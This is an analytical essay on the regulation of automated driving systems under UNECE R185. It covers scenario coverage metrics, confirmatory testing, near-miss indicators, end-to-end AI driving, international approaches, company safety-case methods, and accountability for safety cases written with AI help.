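Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's main provisions on coverage. Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it benefits from a strict reading. Under paragraph 8.3.2.1.2, assessors verify that the combined coverage of virtual, track and real-world tests is "sufficient to support the ADS safety case claims". Manufacturers must state the "methodology, metrics, and targets" they used to judge coverage of the ODD. Their scenarios must include normal driving, situations with an imminent risk of a crash, and failures of the ADS.

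Real-world testing is one of the three kinds of test that assessors consider, but a mileage total would not be enough by itself because it doesn't show which situations the car met. Foretellix concludes that miles driven are not evidence, but none of the provisions it quotes rules them out as evidence.

A single coverage figure for simulation, track and road tests can hide how much of the coverage comes from simulation alone. The earlier parking example has 16 combinations of speed, direction, light and floor. If simulations cover all 16, and track and road tests together cover 8, combined coverage is 100%, but the other 8 combinations have been tested only in simulation. An assessor therefore also needs separate figures for each kind of test.

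These provisions mainly concern coverage of the ODD as the company describes it. The company also chooses the metric and sets the target, and the assessor judges whether the result is reasonable. The evidence has to cover "foreseeable" conditions and events, but the company's engineers might not foresee something that any parent could, such as the seated child in the earlier examples.

The European Commission proposed an explanation of paragraph 8.3.2.1.2 in April 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), assessors could evaluate coverage by four items and how they depend on one another: the operating environment, the behaviours the vehicle must be capable of, the category of scenario, and compliance with traffic rules. No single item is enough, according to a footnote.

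Accounting for interdependencies can greatly lower measured coverage. Suppose the parking car's maker lists 5 environments, 4 behaviours, 6 scenario categories and 3 traffic rules. Six well-chosen tests could include every entry on all four lists, so an assessor who checked each list separately would find 100% coverage of each. But there are 5 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 360 combinations, and six tests cover fewer than 2% of them. Some of the 360 may be impossible, but an assessor would want to know which ones the company excluded and why.

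The company still writes the lists, but a proposal from the engineering organisation SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would let assessors identify situations missing from the company's evidence and request tests of them. An assessor who thought of the seated child could request a test with one. However, the proposal also expects variations on existing tests to be ones the company's test tools can handle. A company whose simulator has no model of a seated child might therefore object, and the assessor would have to press for a track test.

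It is unclear whether the final guidance will keep the Commission's four items. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of the 13 November version mentions test environments and the structure of safety cases, but not the four items. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) reports that the Forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027. The Regulation should take effect about two months earlier, so the first applicants will probably have to work from a draft.

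The coverage paragraph could change as well. According to GlobalAutoRegs, in September 2026 the United Kingdom pointed out mismatches between the Regulation's requirements and its assessment provisions. In its paper, the United Kingdom asks whether section 8, which contains the coverage paragraph, should be kept, changed or deleted. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the UN group responsible plans at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

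### How authorities can check the evidence

Authorities can run confirmatory tests, which check a sample of the manufacturer's claims. A Commission proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would let assessors choose scenarios from the description of the system and its safety case. They could run these scenarios inside the ODD, at its edge or outside it, and some of the tests could be simulations.

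Checking a small sample usually reveals widespread errors. If 10% of the test results in a safety case are wrong, and repeating a test reveals the error, repeating 50 tests chosen at random has a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% are wrong, the chance is 39%. Fifty runs without a failure are also weak evidence that the car is safe, because by the rule of three they show only that the failure rate is below about 6%, with 95% confidence. Assessors who want to find errors may do better by choosing tests near known failures.

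Another proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), covers what should happen when a confirmatory test appears to show a violation. The manufacturer repeats the test. If the result is consistent, it develops a remedy. If not, the two sides discuss the difference and agree on next steps. This procedure could give too much weight to a single repeat. If the car hits a pedestrian dummy in one of every five runs of a scenario, the manufacturer's repeat will pass 80% of the time. Both sides should run such a scenario many times and compare the failure rates.

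Monitoring in service can reveal problems that the tests missed, but it may take a long time. Suppose each of 1,000 cars parks twice a day, and one in 100,000 of these runs ends in a collision with a pedestrian. The first collision then comes after 50 days on average. If the rate is one in 10 million, the average wait is nearly 14 years, and the software will have changed many times by then. A larger fleet reveals the problem sooner because more cars are exposing people to it.

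Near misses can provide an earlier warning than crashes. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of near-miss indicators on American recordings of human driving, which included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883. This means the indicator rates a random crash as more dangerous than a random piece of normal driving 88.3% of the time. Time to collision scored 0.832.

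These scores are useful for comparing indicators, but normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms could still be false. An automated car may also crash for reasons that rarely cause human drivers to crash, and a car that failed to detect a pedestrian may raise no alarm.

### Cars driven by one network

The parking car's safety case has separate claims about the detector, the planner and the emergency brake. An end-to-end system does not divide up this way, because a single AI model handles everything from perception to decision. Japan raised this problem in an October 2026 paper. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the paper, such systems may respond more flexibly and depend less on detailed maps, but it is hard to see how they reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of an accident.

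Japan proposes to identify the issues, then discuss whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, before amending the rules. Until then, a company with an end-to-end system has to meet the same general standard with fewer kinds of evidence. It can't use the miss rate of a separate detector to explain why the whole car is safe, so its argument depends more on tests of the complete vehicle and on their coverage.

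The Netherlands has suggested regulating AI through company procedures instead. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its proposed AI management system would cover training data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring. One advantage, on this view, is that authorities would not have to issue a new approval for each model update. But a company can follow a good procedure and still release a retrained detector with a new fault, so the procedure would have to require fresh tests of each release, as described in the previous section.

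### Europe, the United States, China and UL 4600

The European Union has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended them in March 2026. An interpretation of the 2022 rules by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, includes guidance on generating scenarios, on safety targets and on how to show that a vehicle meets a safety threshold.

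The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, objected that the tests listed in the draft of the 2022 rules mostly concerned other vehicles, even though the rules would also allow driving in cities, where cars meet many pedestrians and cyclists. If the official tests omit a situation, every applicant's evidence may omit it too.

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Federal vehicle standards have to be specific and objective, which is hard to reconcile with a general duty to avoid unreasonable risk. The law firm Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations. It wrote in March that the country had no federal regulation on automated driving comparable to the EU's. A bill in Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would replace the state-by-state rules with a federal framework.

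NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, is updating its voluntary guidance, which dates from 2017. *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* says the agency will publish draft chapters one at a time for public comment. The docket opened on 31 July 2026 and is due to close a year later. Possible chapters include safety cases, testing and remote assistance, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The guidance could influence what companies regard as good practice, but because it is voluntary, it would not give NHTSA the power to reject a weak safety case.

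According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party in January that China was basing its own regulation on the UN draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. *SevDiff* (2026), which presents a diffusion model for generating dangerous traffic, reports that a 2026 Chinese simulation standard, GB/T 47025, recognises synthetic scenarios as part of the national approval process. This gives AI-generated tests a clearer route to acceptance than any of the UN Regulation's provisions that Foretellix quotes.

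UL 4600, the American safety case standard, includes a framework for defining coverage criteria and measuring coverage, according to Mühlenstädt and Bause. As under the UN Regulation, the company must argue that its approach is adequate. A company could use much of the same analysis for both, but meeting UL 4600 does not amount to approval by an authority.

### How Waymo and Aurora decide

Waymo's method for assessing a safety case starts with the individual claims. Reviewers score each claim on whether the company has defined a suitable process and whether it can show that it applied the process. They assess the state of the evidence separately. For the parking car, a written plan for testing at night would support the first score, and records showing that engineers carried out the plan would support the second. If those records came from an old version of the detector, reviewers should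 discover this when they assess the evidence.

Waymo divides hazards into categories and evaluates each along several dimensions, partly to check whether the evidence covers enough and provides enough confidence. It also has criteria for approving new software, which it expects to revise as it grows and collects data from earlier releases, and it accepts that other developers may justify different ones. This flexibility is sensible, since a company with millions of miles of driving data can use measures that a new company can't. It also means that the standard for "ready" can differ between companies and change over time within one company.

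Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, uses a framework that contains every claim the company considers necessary for safe deployment. It adapts the framework to a particular vehicle and its operating conditions. Engineers can then check which relevant claims still lack evidence. This helps prevent them from forgetting a known claim, but it doesn't show them claims that are missing from the framework.

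Outsiders can read about these methods and examine Waymo's published crash figures. They generally can't see the full set of scenarios, the results of failed tests or managers' reasons for accepting a remaining risk. They can therefore judge whether the methods are sensible, and to some extent whether the cars do well on the road, but not whether the evidence for a particular release is complete.

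### A company arguing for its own product

Under these arrangements, the company writes the safety case, chooses most of the tests and profits if the authority accepts the result. Even honest engineers may build the argument around whatever evidence they have, a bias that Loba and colleagues warn about. An assessor sees the evidence only after the company has selected it. If the documents remain confidential, independent researchers cannot check whether a situation was left out because it was impossible, rare or inconvenient.

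Secrecy can also be a problem between companies. The United Kingdom and its vehicle approval agency considered letting a supplier get approval for a driving system separately from the vehicle. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of their paper, this could avoid repeating the same assessment for different vehicles, but a company might withhold information, and legal responsibility could become unclear. For example, if a supplier knew that its detector performs badly in low light and the carmaker knew that the headlights are weak, neither would see the whole danger unless they shared those facts.

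Defenders of safety cases can answer that a fixed test would not remove the conflict of interest. A company could tune its car to pass the test, and the authority would need a new test whenever technology or traffic changed. The company also knows its product best, so it makes sense to require it to explain the risks and show its evidence. Auditors can then check whether it followed its procedures, and confirmatory tests and monitoring can show whether its results and predictions were right.

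This defence is strongest if assessors can see failed tests and choose scenarios themselves. If they see only a finished document, they depend on what the company chose to include. Monitoring is a weaker safeguard against rare, severe accidents, because the first clear evidence may be a death. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, welcomes the rules but calls them the beginning of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology.

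Publishing everything, including a detailed list of failures, could help someone attack the cars, and companies might record fewer doubts if competitors could read them. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the scenario categories, coverage targets, numbers of failures and important assumptions, and to give assessors access to the underlying data. Outsiders could then point out a missing category without seeing the driving software.

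### Who answers for a generated safety case

The UN working groups have discussed AI, but mostly as something that drives the car. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*, associations of carmakers and suppliers submitted a paper in December 2025 to clarify a statement in the draft about the use of AI. The Japanese and Dutch papers concern AI in the vehicle. The provisions that Foretellix quotes don't mention AI-written safety cases, and neither prohibit them nor give them special status.

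The Regulation places the duties on the manufacturer. If a manufacturer submits a test result that a language model invented, it has submitted false evidence and must answer to the approval authority for it, just as if an employee had invented the result. National law determines who pays compensation after an accident, and the manufacturer may be able to recover some of its costs from a supplier, but the evidence would still be false.

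AI that generates scenarios fits the Regulation more easily than AI that writes the safety argument. The manufacturer must document how it identifies and generates scenarios, and show that its simulation tools are credible. The quoted provisions contain no equivalent test for a program that drafts claims. An authority could still examine that program as part of the safety management system, by asking which model the company used, what documents it received, and how engineers checked the result.

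A signature is useful only if the person signing can investigate the claims and stop the release. In one workable arrangement, a named engineer approves each major claim and a named manager accepts each remaining risk. The record should identify the parts that a program wrote and link them to the original evidence. When a supplier provides part of the safety case, its engineers should sign that part, and the carmaker should sign the claim that all the parts work together.

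Frequent updates make this arrangement hard to sustain. If a program can rewrite the safety case in an hour but a proper review takes four weeks, a company that releases software every two weeks will always have updates waiting. It can hire more reviewers, release less often or limit the review to changed claims. The last option is the cheapest, but someone must show that the unchanged claims still hold, which is difficult when the company has retrained a network that the whole car depends on.
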